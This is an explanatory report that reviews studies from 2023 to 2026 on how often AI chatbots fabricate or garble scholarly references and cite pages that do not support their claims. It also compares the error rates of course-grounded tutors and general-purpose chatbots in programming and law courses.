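When a chatbot uses web search, it sends queries to a search engine, reads the pages that come back and attaches links to its answer. Because it can copy links from the search results, the linked pages usually exist. But the model still writes the sentences, and often the author names and dates, so it can garble those details or cite a real page for a claim the page does not support.

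### How researchers check a reference

A researcher who finds a cited work through the manual check that Naddaf and Quill describe still has to compare its title, authors, journal and year with the reference. If nothing matches, the researcher has to search more widely. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues (2025) also searched by author and tried four search tools besides Google Scholar before calling a reference fabricated.

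A working DOI is not enough to show that a reference is real. Linardon's team found 33 fabricated references with DOIs, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, describe a model that gave the exact title of a published heart study with the database number of a paper on orthodontics. Even when a reference's title and identifiers are correct, someone has to read the work to tell whether it supports the claim.

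Software can check whether references exist faster than people can, but less exactly. It compares each title with the records in several databases and accepts any match above a chosen level of similarity. Xu and colleagues reread 400 references that their program had rejected and agreed with 392 of the rejections. Naser used a stricter cut-off for the main results. Of 75 references that fell just below it, 71 were real, so the published rates somewhat overstate how often chatbots invent references.

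Chatbots did badly at checking references in a 2025 test. Xu and colleagues showed each of 13 models 100 references, half of them real, with web search enabled. The models judged 38% correctly on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement between models was a better guide in Naser's test, where 95.6% of the works that three or more models named independently were real. Relying on agreement probably favours famous works, which a student could find in a textbook anyway.

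Invented references also get past authors, reviewers and editors. An audit found them in about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023 (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles at the time of the audit (University of Eastern Finland, *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*).

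### Six literature reviews by GPT-4o

The most widely quoted figures of 2025 come from Linardon's experiment at Deakin University in Australia. In June 2025 the team asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write six literature reviews of about 2,000 words, each with at least 20 citations to peer-reviewed work. The reviews covered major depressive disorder, which has a vast literature; binge eating disorder, which has a moderate one; and body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance, which has a small one. For each disorder, GPT-4o wrote a general overview and a narrower review of digital treatments, each in a new session.

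The six reviews contained 176 citations, of which 35 (19.9%) referred to works that do not exist. Of the 141 citations to real works, 64 (45.4%) had at least one error. DOIs had the highest error rate and were wrong in 38% of the real references that gave one. Volume and page numbers were wrong in about 30%, and the author list in 15%.

| Disorder | Citations | Work does not exist | Real work, wrong details | Fully correct |
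|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 23 (34%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 24 (50%) | 10 (21%) |
| All | 176 | 35 (20%) | 64 (36%) | 77 (44%) |

Of the 176 citations GPT-4o wrote, 35 (19.9%) were invented and 64 (36.4%) were real but had wrong details, so 99 (56%) were faulty. The paper's abstract gives the share as nearly two-thirds, which matches the sum of 19.9% and 45.4%, the share of real citations with wrong details. Headlines that added those two percentages were wrong, because the first is a share of all 176 citations and the second is a share of only the 141 real ones. Adding them overstates the number of faulty citations by about 16. The paper's discussion also mistakenly gives 77 as the number of real citations with errors, when 77 is the number without any.

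GPT-4o invented 6% of its citations on depression and nearly 30% on each of the two less-studied disorders, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Only about one in five of its citations on body dysmorphic disorder was correct in every detail.

The evidence that chatbots invent more citations on narrower topics is weaker. GPT-4o invented 24% of the citations in the narrower reviews and 17% in the overviews, and a gap of that size could easily be chance. Between the overview and the narrower review, the share rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. The team also collected only one reply to each prompt, and citations within a reply are not independent, so a single bad reply could have produced much of the pattern.

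### The Michigan chemistry essays

In the University of Michigan Library's *Fake It 'Til You Make It*, students in two of the university's chemistry courses wrote essays with the help of ChatGPT, Claude or U-M GPT, the university's own chatbot service, and then had to verify every reference the chatbot had supplied. Of the 456 references, 47% contained at least one fabricated element, typically a wrong year, issue or volume. The exercise made many of the students more critical of the chatbots' output.

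Michigan's 47% includes references with any kind of fault, such as a real article from 2019 cited with the date 2018. The 19.9% from the GPT-4o experiment excludes errors of that kind. The comparable figure from that experiment is 56%, which includes every kind of fault, so the two results are fairly close. Comparing 47% with 19.9% would wrongly suggest that the chemistry students had fared more than twice as badly.

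The library does not say how many of the 456 works were invented. In an average essay, about 26% of references had wrong titles. Invented works would be among these, so they probably made up no more than about a quarter of the total. However, several students said that none of the references for their topic existed. The library also gives no model versions, so the figures can't be assigned to a generation of chatbots.

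References to well-known journals such as the *Nature* family were correct more often than references to the specialist chemistry journals that matter most in these courses. Of the references that the students confirmed as genuine, only 58% were relevant to the essay.

### References written from memory, 2023 to 2026

The earliest widely cited rates are for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which students no longer use. In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked both models for short literature reviews on 42 topics. According to Linardon, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, and 43% and 24% of the real ones had substantive errors. Combining these rates gives 74% faulty citations for GPT-3.5 (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.43) and 38% for GPT-4 (0.18 + 0.82 × 0.24).

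The next table compares those rates with later ones. "Not found" means no database record matched, which usually means the work does not exist.

| Study | Model | Date | Task | Invented or not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | 2023 | Short reviews, 42 topics | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | 2023 | The same | 18% |
| Linardon | GPT-4o | June 2025 | Six mental-health reviews | 20% |
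| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5, search off | Published 2026 | Fixed-length lists, computer science | 43% |
| Xu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, search off | Published 2026 | The same | 21% |
| Naser | GPT-5-mini | Published 2026 | Reference lists, four fields | 11% |
| Naser | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Published 2026 | The same | 57% |
| Topaz and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | April–July 2026 | One missing biomedical reference | 13% |
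| Topaz and colleagues | Five models released in 2026 | April–July 2026 | The same | 35% |
| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, low effort | Published 2026 | 20 works related to a given paper | 12% |
| Mobini and colleagues | GPT-5.5, high effort | Published 2026 | The same | 7% |

Measured rates of invented references do not fall steadily with time, largely because the tasks differ so much. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 works in each of 40 fields of computer science. Across all settings, the share of invented references ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. The average for a field ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. The instructions required an exact number of references and forbade an empty reply, so a model that could not produce enough real works had to invent the rest. Xu and colleagues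 call the results a controlled baseline and warn against reading them as rates for ordinary use.

Requiring a fixed number of references may help explain why GPT-5 did so much worse there than the smaller GPT-5-mini did in Naser's test. Naser's prompts allowed some variation in the number of references, and GPT-5-mini wrote 3,555, while eight of the other models each wrote between about 6,800 and 9,000. A shorter list can leave out the works a model is least likely to cite correctly. The two tests also covered different subjects, which may explain part of the gap. A student who asks for fifteen sources because the assignment requires fifteen is setting something like the harder, fixed-number task.

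All ten models Naser tested also invented references more often when asked for "recent and influential" works than for "seminal and foundational" ones, with gaps from 12 percentage points for GPT-5-mini to 24 for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Many assignments ask for recent sources, which models' training data covers least well.

Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked 26 models to supply it with title, authors, journal, year and an identifier such as a DOI. Across 24,518 replies, the models fabricated 55.4% of the references, and the five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3%. In 50 of the 69 passages, the original reference was itself fabricated. Some of those passages may have no real paper that fits, which would make a model more likely to invent one. The references the models invented almost never matched the originals.

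Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate in that test, 10.2%, but this figure is misleading because the model declined to supply a reference in 52.1% of its replies. When it did answer, it fabricated 21.3% of the time, more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined. Only one model besides Opus 4.8 declined more than 3% of the time. The high refusal rate is partly a strength, because a false reference does a student more harm than being told that the chatbot can't supply a reliable one.

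A model can also find the right paper and describe it wrongly. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each named a real paper with a working identifier in about 77% of replies. Every detail was correct in 54.6% of Opus's replies, the best result of the 26 models, but in only 19.9% of Sonnet's. Most of the difference came from the author lists. Models usually gave the correct first author and made up the others, and only 52% of the author lists on traceable references were right. The journal and year were right more than 95% of the time. A student who checks only the first author, year and title will miss these errors.

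GPT-5.5 got every detail right in 48.1% of its replies to Topaz and colleagues. It looks better when it can choose what to cite. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave it the titles and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, without web search. Their program confirmed 78.3% of the works as real at the low reasoning setting and 84.8% at the high setting. Most of the rest were possible matches or not found, and Mobini and colleagues stress that a failed search doesn't prove that a work is imaginary. They accepted a reference if about half of its authors matched, so many confirmed references could still contain invented co-authors.

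*AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) describes a much smaller test, a physics literature search in July 2026 in which all 44 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5 had the correct title, authors, year and journal. Only four of them were among the works a human expert had chosen for the same project, partly because such choices are subjective. With no errors in 44 references, the true error rate could still be as high as about 7%.

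Small models remain the least reliable. When Topaz and colleagues tested models of several sizes from the same company, the smallest always gave the fewest traceable references, and Mistral's Ministral 3B gave none. Newer models aren't always better, either. In Naser's test, the rate of faulty references fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini but rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

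### When the chatbot searches the web

Error rates for sources cited from memory still matter because chatbots do not always search the web. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 everyday prompts to several models and let each decide whether to search. GPT-5.3-chat searched for 14% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 83%. Chatbots probably search more often when asked for sources, but a student can't assume that a given answer came from a search.

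Chatbots rarely invent sources when they can search the web. Amani and colleagues collected 171,264 conversations that 613 people had donated from their ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek accounts, and found that only 1–2% of the links the chatbots cited were invented. The links went to all kinds of web pages, and nobody has shown that the rate is the same for the scholarly references in an essay.

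Tests on older models gave higher rates. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open every link in ten systems' answers to research questions. If a link failed and the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, had no copy, they counted it as invented. This method would also count real pages that the archive had never saved. By this measure, 3–13% of the links were invented. The highest rate came from the "deep research" mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which runs many searches and writes a long report with an average of 113 links.

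Rao and colleagues also compared 32 academic fields, using GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The share of links that did not open, because the page had vanished or had never existed, ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. When the three models could check links with a tool and revise their answers, the share fell below 1%. The tool helps only if the model is capable enough to use it, since GPT-5-nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected.

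With search on, chatbots garble the details of sources much more often than they invent sources. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with their search tools switched on, for references to 931 real papers in BibTeX, a standard format that reference managers read. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. Most faults were omissions, such as a missing DOI or issue number, and only 1.8% of the details were pure invention. Many of these faults would lose a student a mark but would not mislead anyone.

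The models' references were more accurate for well-known papers, even though they could look up every paper. Details were right 92.7% of the time for highly cited papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Page numbers for the recent papers were right only 41% of the time. The models were apparently relying on memory or failing to extract details from the pages they found. Rao and Callison-Burch then had the models revise their references against official publication records, which raised the share that were fully correct from 50.9% to 78.3%.

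By contrast, Xu and colleagues found that turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning barely changed the average rate of invented references (52.7% without and 54.8% with) and raised GPT-5's rate by 16 percentage points. They reached the models through an intermediary service, so the search setting may not have worked like the search built into ChatGPT. Their result suggests that turning on search does not guarantee that the model looks anything up.

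### Real sources that do not support the claim

A working link to a page on the right subject can still fail to support the sentence it follows. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, measured this at the accounting firm PwC. They gave 14 models a search tool and asked for cited reports on research questions, then had a language model compare each cited sentence with the linked page. The table shows results for some of the models.

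| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

The last column probably makes the models look worse than they are. The judge marked a claim as unsupported when it was uncertain. Onweller and colleagues also applied a link at the end of a passage to all the earlier sentences that had no link, although the model may have meant it only for the last one. But the ranking matters even if the levels are too low. GPT-5.4 had a perfect score for working links but supported fewer than half of its claims, so a student who checks that a few links open learns almost nothing about whether the report is right.

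The donated conversations show the same weakness on a smaller scale. Amani and colleagues split answers into single claims and ran an entailment check on each, a method that agreed with human judgement 93% of the time. At least 15–20% of the claims had no support in any page the chatbot had cited or retrieved, and these claims also scored lowest for factual accuracy. Other claims were supported only by a page the chatbot had read but not cited, so a student following the links would not find the support. Course tutors that cite textbook pages have the same problem.

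Onweller and colleagues found that models cited sources less accurately when they could search more before writing. When models could use their tools at most twice, the cited page supported 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With a limit of 150 uses, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic. This is probably because a model that has read many pages mixes up which fact came from which page. A long automated report with dozens of links may therefore need more checking per claim than a short answer with two.

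## Do tutors built on course materials make fewer errors?

A tutor built on course materials has far fewer pages to mix up than a chatbot searching the web, and it has the deadlines and project rules that a general-purpose chatbot lacks. In programming courses, these tutors gave fewer wrong or misleading answers than ChatGPT, but in a contracts course, a tutor with the casebook did no better than a strong general-purpose model without it.

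To measure the effect of course materials, researchers would ideally ask the same language model the same questions with and without them, and not tell graders which answers used the materials. The contracts study comes close to this design. The studies in programming courses also changed other things, such as the model's instructions and the length of its answers, so the materials may not account for all of the gains.

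### A web course at Michigan

O'Dell and DeOrio (2025), in *Specialist vs. Generalist Generative AI for Student Learning*, tested six GPT-4 tutors in a University of Michigan course whose students build five web projects. One tutor covered the whole course and the other five covered one project each. For each question, the tutor retrieved up to four documents from a collection of project specifications, tutorials, lecture and lab slides, and about 2,500 threads from the course forum. O'Dell and DeOrio compared the tutors with ChatGPT Pro, which also used GPT-4 but had none of the documents.

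The test used 340 questions that students had posted on the forum. An instructor typed each one into the course-wide tutor, the tutor for that project and ChatGPT, then judged the three answers. An answer counted as correct if it was right for the question as the student had worded it, taken in isolation. It counted as helpful if it would get the student further with the project and course staff would consider it reasonable advice. The instructors also picked the best answer, with ties allowed.

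| Chatbot | Correct | Helpful | Among the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course-wide tutor | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| One-project tutors | 77% | 70% | 59% |
| ChatGPT | 70% | 26% | 9% |

The course-wide tutor was wrong on about 68 of the 340 questions and ChatGPT on about 102. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.012), but it is much smaller than the gap in helpfulness. At least 44% of ChatGPT's answers were correct but unhelpful, since 70% were correct and only 26% were helpful.

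One student asked whether the times shown on a web page should update while the page is open. The answer depends on the project's requirements. The course-wide tutor replied that the times need to change only when the page reloads, while ChatGPT described the advantages of each option and left the choice to the student. Nothing in ChatGPT's reply is false, so a grader who considers the question in isolation could mark it correct. Much of the benefit of the course documents came from fitting answers to the assignment in this way, and less came from preventing outright falsehoods.

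Correctness depended more on the subject of the question than on the documents. The course-wide tutor correctly answered 96% of questions about the first project, a program that generates simple web pages, but only 65% of questions about the last project, a search engine. Narrowing a tutor to one project did not help, which is useful to an instructor who would rather maintain one tutor than five.

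Two features of the test probably favoured the tutors. First, the 340 questions came from the same pool of forum posts as the threads in the tutors' collection. Students on a large course often ask similar questions, so a tutor may sometimes have found an instructor's reply to a nearly identical one. In real use, a tutor would have this advantage in a long-running course but not in a new one. Second, the instructors knew which chatbot had written each answer. Removing the names might not have hidden this, because the tutors had instructions to keep their answers as short as possible and ChatGPT tended to write long lists. Such bias could explain some of the 10-point gap in correctness, but it seems unlikely to have produced the 44-point gap in helpfulness.

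DeOrio also took part in the second Michigan study, so the two studies are not independent. In the winter 2025 semester, Szuch and colleagues gave students a GPT-4o tutor for the search-engine project. The tutor sent the model each question along with the whole project specification and the page of software documentation the student was reading. The team later asked ChatGPT 93 of the students' questions. The tutor gave misleading answers to 13 of them (14%) and ChatGPT to 44 (47%).

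Sampling error can't explain a gap of that size. With 93 questions, the tutor's true rate is probably between 8% and 22%, and ChatGPT's between 38% and 57%. The design of the comparison matters more, because it put ChatGPT at a disadvantage in several ways.

ChatGPT did not have the project specification. The students had typed their questions into a tutor that already had it, so they had no reason to explain what they were building. Someone using ChatGPT for the same project can paste in the specification, but neither Michigan study tested that. The 47% is best read as the rate for questions copied into ChatGPT with no context.

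The tutor's instructions also matched the marking criteria. Szuch and colleagues counted advice beyond the scope of the course as misleading, and they had told the tutor not to suggest features missing from the project description. ChatGPT had no such instruction. They counted this advice together with false statements, so the results don't show how many of the 44 answers were false and how many only suggested a technique the course did not use. Counting out-of-scope advice as misleading helps explain why ChatGPT's 47% is higher than the 30% of incorrect answers in the earlier study, even though ChatGPT was running a newer model.

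Brevity probably helped as well, since longer answers have more room for errors. The tutor was told to be very brief and to give no code. It included code in 17 of its 93 answers, averaging about two lines, while ChatGPT included code in 59, averaging about 14 lines. The grading was not blind, and each answer had only one grader.

Even so, one of the 93 questions shows an advantage that the tutor would probably keep in a fairer test. A student pasted in about 20 lines of Python and asked whether it would work. The tutor and ChatGPT both spotted small syntax errors. The tutor also compared the code with the project's requirements and warned the student against building more than was required. ChatGPT suggested a different approach that strayed further from the project.

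Results were similar in a third programming course. *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026) reports that Hicke and colleagues tested GPT-4 on questions from the forum of an introductory course. With retrieval, its accuracy score rose from 0.40 to 0.73, and its score for usefulness to instructors rose from 0.28 to 0.65. The accuracy score combined factual correctness with groundedness, meaning support in the source documents. A model without the documents could lose points for groundedness even when its answer was true, so the 33-point rise overstates the gain in correctness alone.

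### Two tutors with the same course files

At Georgia Tech, Taneja and colleagues compared the course tutor Jill Watson with OpenAI's Assistants service, which let developers build a chatbot that reads uploaded files. Both systems used the same November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 and had the documents of a course on artificial intelligence, so the test did not compare a course tutor with an ordinary chatbot.

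Four students wrote 150 questions from the syllabus, the e-book and the video transcripts. They deliberately included some that the documents could not answer, for which the right reply was "I don't know". People marked each answer as a pass or a fail, with good agreement (κ = 0.76). Jill Watson passed on 76.7% of the questions, the Assistants service on 31.3%, and an older Jill Watson, which looked answers up in a hand-built database, on 26.0%.

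The graders then labelled which failures were harmful, meaning misleading answers or misinformation that could hurt a student. Taneja and colleagues report that 5.7% of Jill Watson's failures and 16.5% of the Assistants service's failures were harmful. Because the Assistants service also failed about three times as often, the next table converts the figures into counts out of all 150 questions. One answer can appear in more than one row.

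| Outcome, out of 150 | Jill Watson | OpenAI Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 115 (77%) | 47 (31%) |
| Failed | 35 (23%) | 103 (69%) |
| Failed and harmful | 2 (1%) | 17 (11%) |
| Failed and confusing or plainly wrong | 22 (15%) | 75 (50%) |
| Failed, with signs of poor retrieval | 20 (13%) | 70 (47%) |

Per question, the Assistants service gave harmful answers more than eight times as often as Jill Watson, while the ratio of the published percentages is about three. Jill Watson gave only two harmful answers, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

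Both systems had the course files, so the 45-point gap between them shows how much the result depends on how the software uses the files, not whether grounding beats no grounding. Taneja and colleagues attribute Jill Watson's better result to how it prepares and searches its documents, and to instructions to use only the passages it has found and admit when they contain no answer. They suspect that the Assistants service searched badly formatted text and discouraged its model from saying "I don't know". Reluctance to say so would have lowered its score on the unanswerable questions.

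A small test outside education had a similar result. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) gave three products the same documents and asked questions about them. Google's NotebookLM, which answers from files its user uploads, hallucinated in 2 of 15 answers, compared with 6 of 15 for ChatGPT and 4 of 10 for Gemini. With so few answers, a gap like the one between NotebookLM and ChatGPT would arise by chance about one time in five. Still, a chatbot with uploaded lecture notes is not equivalent to a purpose-built tutor.

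### Patent law and criminal law

Law teachers were among the first to test tutors on questions that need argument as well as facts. In a 2025 study, the law professors Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, Amy Motomura, Jason Reinecke and Jonathan Masur gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and NotebookLM the text of a patent law casebook by Masur and Ouellette. They asked each tool 185 questions, some from their own students, told it to answer only from the casebook, and graded the answers themselves. TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?* reproduces the abstract, which reports the results.

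| Tool | Harmful for learning | Incomplete or with minor errors | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 25% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 31% | 55% |
| NotebookLM | 31% | 32% | 37% |

Even with the right book supplied, the best of the three tools gave a harmful answer to about one question in seven. None of the four professors would recommend the tools to students. They also did not expect the tools to save them time, because someone would have to check every reply for errors.

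The companies responded in a New York Times article that The Star republished as *Welcome to campus. Here's your ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI said the 250,000-word casebook was more than twice as long as the text GPT-4o can process at once. Anthropic said the study was of limited use because it did not compare the AI tools with people. Google said its models had become more accurate since the test.

OpenAI's reply helps explain GPT-4o's errors, but they are still relevant to students, who also upload whole textbooks. Length is unlikely to be the full explanation, since NotebookLM, which is built for long documents, did worst. Anthropic's objection is fair, because a chatbot's harmful answers matter less if a tired professor after class would have given them just as often, and the study could not show whether that was so. Google's claim was plausible, and later tests are relevant to it. The study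 also did not test the tools without the casebook, so it shows that grounding does not eliminate errors but not whether it reduces them.

A criminal law course in Australia used an even more controlled tutor, which still made many errors. Armin Alimardani and Emma Jane describe their chatbot, SmartTest, in the University of Wollongong's *Researchers created a chatbot to help teach a university law class*. Instructors gave SmartTest the questions and model answers. It asked students the questions, commented on their attempts and guided them with further questions. About 35 students took part in each of five rounds in 2023, when SmartTest ran on GPT-4.

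In the first three rounds, students worked through short scenarios, deciding, for example, whether a character was guilty of theft. Between 40% and 54% of the conversations contained inaccurate or misleading feedback. The last two rounds used simple short-answer questions, such as what the maximum sentencing discount is for a guilty plea, and the rate fell to between 6% and 27%. SmartTest sometimes told students that a wrong answer was right and then gave the correct one.

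These rates are per conversation, so they look worse than rates per answer. The difference between the two kinds of question is more informative. A model answer supplies the facts, but to judge a student's argument about a theft, the chatbot has to follow reasoning that the model answer may not cover.

Alimardani and Jane also replayed conversations in which SmartTest had given poor feedback, using newer models including GPT-4.5. The newer models were not consistently better. Because the conversations were chosen for GPT-4's failures, the results don't show how often a newer model would fail on ordinary ones. Alimardani and Jane didn't test a chatbot without the model answers, so their study doesn't show how much, if at all, those answers reduced errors.

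### Contracts with and without the casebook

Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026), in *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, made the comparison with people that Anthropic had asked for, and also tested a strong model without the casebook. The Stanford-led team recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools who all teach contracts from the same casebook. The professors submitted questions like those first-year students ask in office hours. The team chose 40, with ten each on particular cases or statutes, legal doctrine, hypothetical disputes, and the reasons for a rule.

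Each professor then answered ten questions that colleagues had written, aiming to spend no more than three minutes on each and do no research, as if students were waiting in line. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 40 questions without course materials. NotebookLM, which largely ran on the same model, answered them using the casebook. Both had instructions to reply as a contracts professor would, in about 90 words.

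In August 2025 the professors compared pairs of unlabelled answers 2,918 times, never judging their own. For each pair, they chose the answer they would rather give to a student, and they could flag either one as harmful to learning. Each source's harm rate was the share of judges who flagged an answer, averaged over all the answers from that source.

The rate was 3.4% for Gemini, 3.6% for NotebookLM and 12.1% for the professors, whose individual rates ran from 1% to almost 40%. Judges also preferred the models' answers about three times out of four, with a similar lead in all four kinds of question. The law professors had three minutes and no notes, which made them easier to beat but is close to what a student gets after class.

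The casebook brought no measurable gain. Harm rates were almost identical with and without it, and judges preferred NotebookLM's answer in only 40% of direct comparisons between the two systems. NotebookLM won just 42% of comparisons on the questions that the professors had labelled as answerable from the casebook, where the casebook should have helped most.

Salinas and colleagues suggest three reasons, which could all be true at once. Gemini's training may already cover first-year contract law so well that the book adds little. Long source documents may contain irrelevant passages that make it harder for the model to use the relevant one. The hidden instructions and settings that turn a model into a product such as NotebookLM may weaken the teaching skills that Google trained into Gemini.

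The team's instructions may be a fourth reason. They told NotebookLM not to cite any case outside the casebook, while Gemini could use anything from its training. A professor may well prefer the answer with the wider range on a question about why courts disfavour punitive damages in contract law.

The study also left out the questions for which a course tutor is most useful. To make the answers comparable across schools, the team kept references to any one professor's lectures or slides out of the questions, so nobody asked when a paper was due, which cases would be on the exam or how a particular professor defines consideration. The result therefore applies to general doctrine, and an instructor can learn little from it about a tutor that also has the syllabus and lecture notes.

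To cover more systems, the team then used Meta's Llama-4 Maverick as a judge, after confirming that it agreed with the majority of professors as often as the most typical professor did. NotebookLM again ranked well below plain Gemini 2.5 Pro, and so did a commercial tutor that ran on the same model and had the casebook. Claude Opus 4.7 came first, followed by GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all the systems beat the professors on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Language models have known biases as judges, such as favoring longer answers, so small differences in this ranking deserve little weight.

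### Why the two law studies disagree

NotebookLM gave harmful answers 31% of the time in the patent study and 3.6% of the time in the contracts study. Much of the difference lies in what counted as harmful. In the patent study, the four professors graded every reply for acceptability. In the contracts study, the judges' main task was to choose between two answers, and flagging harm was optional. The contracts rate is also an average over judges, so if one judge in ten noticed a misstated rule and flagged it, that answer would add only a tenth as much to the rate as one that every judge flagged. A grader in the patent study who noticed the same mistake could fail the answer outright.

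This makes the rates for contracts low in absolute terms, but it affects the professors' answers as well as the models'. The models still drew fewer flags than the professors, and Gemini and NotebookLM still tied.

The questions differed too. The contracts team avoided niche topics and kept the answers short. The patent questions included some that real students had asked, and the graders knew the source well because two of them had written it. Patent law is also more specialised than first-year contracts, so its details probably appear less often in a model's training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that these rarer facts are the ones models get wrong.

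Newer models also account for some of the gap. Salinas and colleagues point out that they tested models trained to reason before answering, which the patent study did not, and in their extended ranking Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly better with reasoning switched on. NotebookLM had probably changed models between the two studies too. Because the standard, the questions and the models all changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the fall from 31% to 3.6% was progress.

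### Where course materials help

The next table puts the comparisons together, with every figure restated as a rate of bad answers.

| Study | Questions | Model and date | Counted as bad | With course materials | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Dell and DeOrio | 340 from a web course's forum | GPT-4, published 2025 | Incorrect | 20–23% | 30% |
| O'Dell and DeOrio | The same | The same | Unhelpful | 30% | 74% |
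| Szuch and colleagues | 93 on a web project | GPT-4o, 2025 | Misleading | 14% | 47% |
| Salinas and colleagues | 40 on contracts | Gemini 2.5 Pro, August 2025 | Flagged as harmful | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Taneja and colleagues | 150 on an AI course | GPT-3.5, November 2023 version | Failed | 23% (Jill Watson), 69% (OpenAI Assistants) | Not tested |
| Ouellette and colleagues | 185 on patent law | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and NotebookLM, published 2025 | Harmful for learning | 26%, 14% and 31% | Not tested |
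| Alimardani and Jane | Criminal-law scenarios | GPT-4, 2023 | Error in the conversation | 40–54% | Not tested |
| Alimardani and Jane | Short criminal-law questions | GPT-4, 2023 | Error in the conversation | 6–27% | Not tested |

Only the web and contracts courses allow a comparison between the last two columns, and they differ in what GPT-4 could have learned from its training. It could not have learned what a Michigan instructor wants to happen when a page reloads, but the rule that a counteroffer ends the original offer appears in many texts. Course materials help most when they contain something the model could not have learned elsewhere, or something that contradicts what it did learn.

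Researchers can create the second situation on purpose. Jain, Cui and Chen (2025), in *Aligning LLMs for the Classroom with Knowledge-Based Retrieval*, used 3,005 questions on five secondary-school textbooks whose facts other researchers had altered. One altered book states that night-vision goggles detect ultraviolet light, when they actually detect infrared. A model that relies on memory will answer "infrared", which is marked wrong because the question tests whether the system follows the book. The most accurate of the three retrieval methods they compared turns the text into a network of linked people, places and concepts, then searches the part nearest the question.

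Real courses contain milder versions of this conflict, such as a lecturer's unusual definition or a coding rule that professional programmers ignore. In these cases, a tutor that follows the course materials will be right where a general-purpose chatbot is wrong, but it will also repeat any mistake in the lecturer's slides.

The strength of the model matters too. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, tested two models on 477 questions about an undergraduate maths textbook, with and without pages from the book. They scored each answer by how many words it shared with a reference answer. If p is the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and r is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, the score is

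F1 = 2pr / (p + r)

If a 50-word answer shares 25 words with a 40-word reference, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.625, and its F1 score is 0.56. The measure is crude because two correct proofs worded differently get a low score when compared.

| Model | Without the textbook | Best score with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.475 | 0.552 | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, run on the university's own hardware | 0.276 | 0.384 | 39% |

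The weaker model gained more from the book, which fits the idea that Gemini gained nothing from the casebook because it already had the legal knowledge. *Build AI Assistants using Large Language Models and Agents* (2025) found that retrieval also made three open models more accurate and more consistent on conceptual questions in biomechanics. Some of the gain in the maths test may come from wording. GPT-4o-mini wrote the reference answers from the textbook's pages, and a model given the same page will tend to reuse its phrases whether or not its mathematics improves.

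More text brought little further improvement. With one widely used search model, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.531 when given one page and 0.543 when given ten. The network-based method supplied roughly 13 times as much text as a typical five-page search and scored about 0.525, below the best results from a few pages. This is weak support for the suggestion that too much casebook text hurt NotebookLM's performance.

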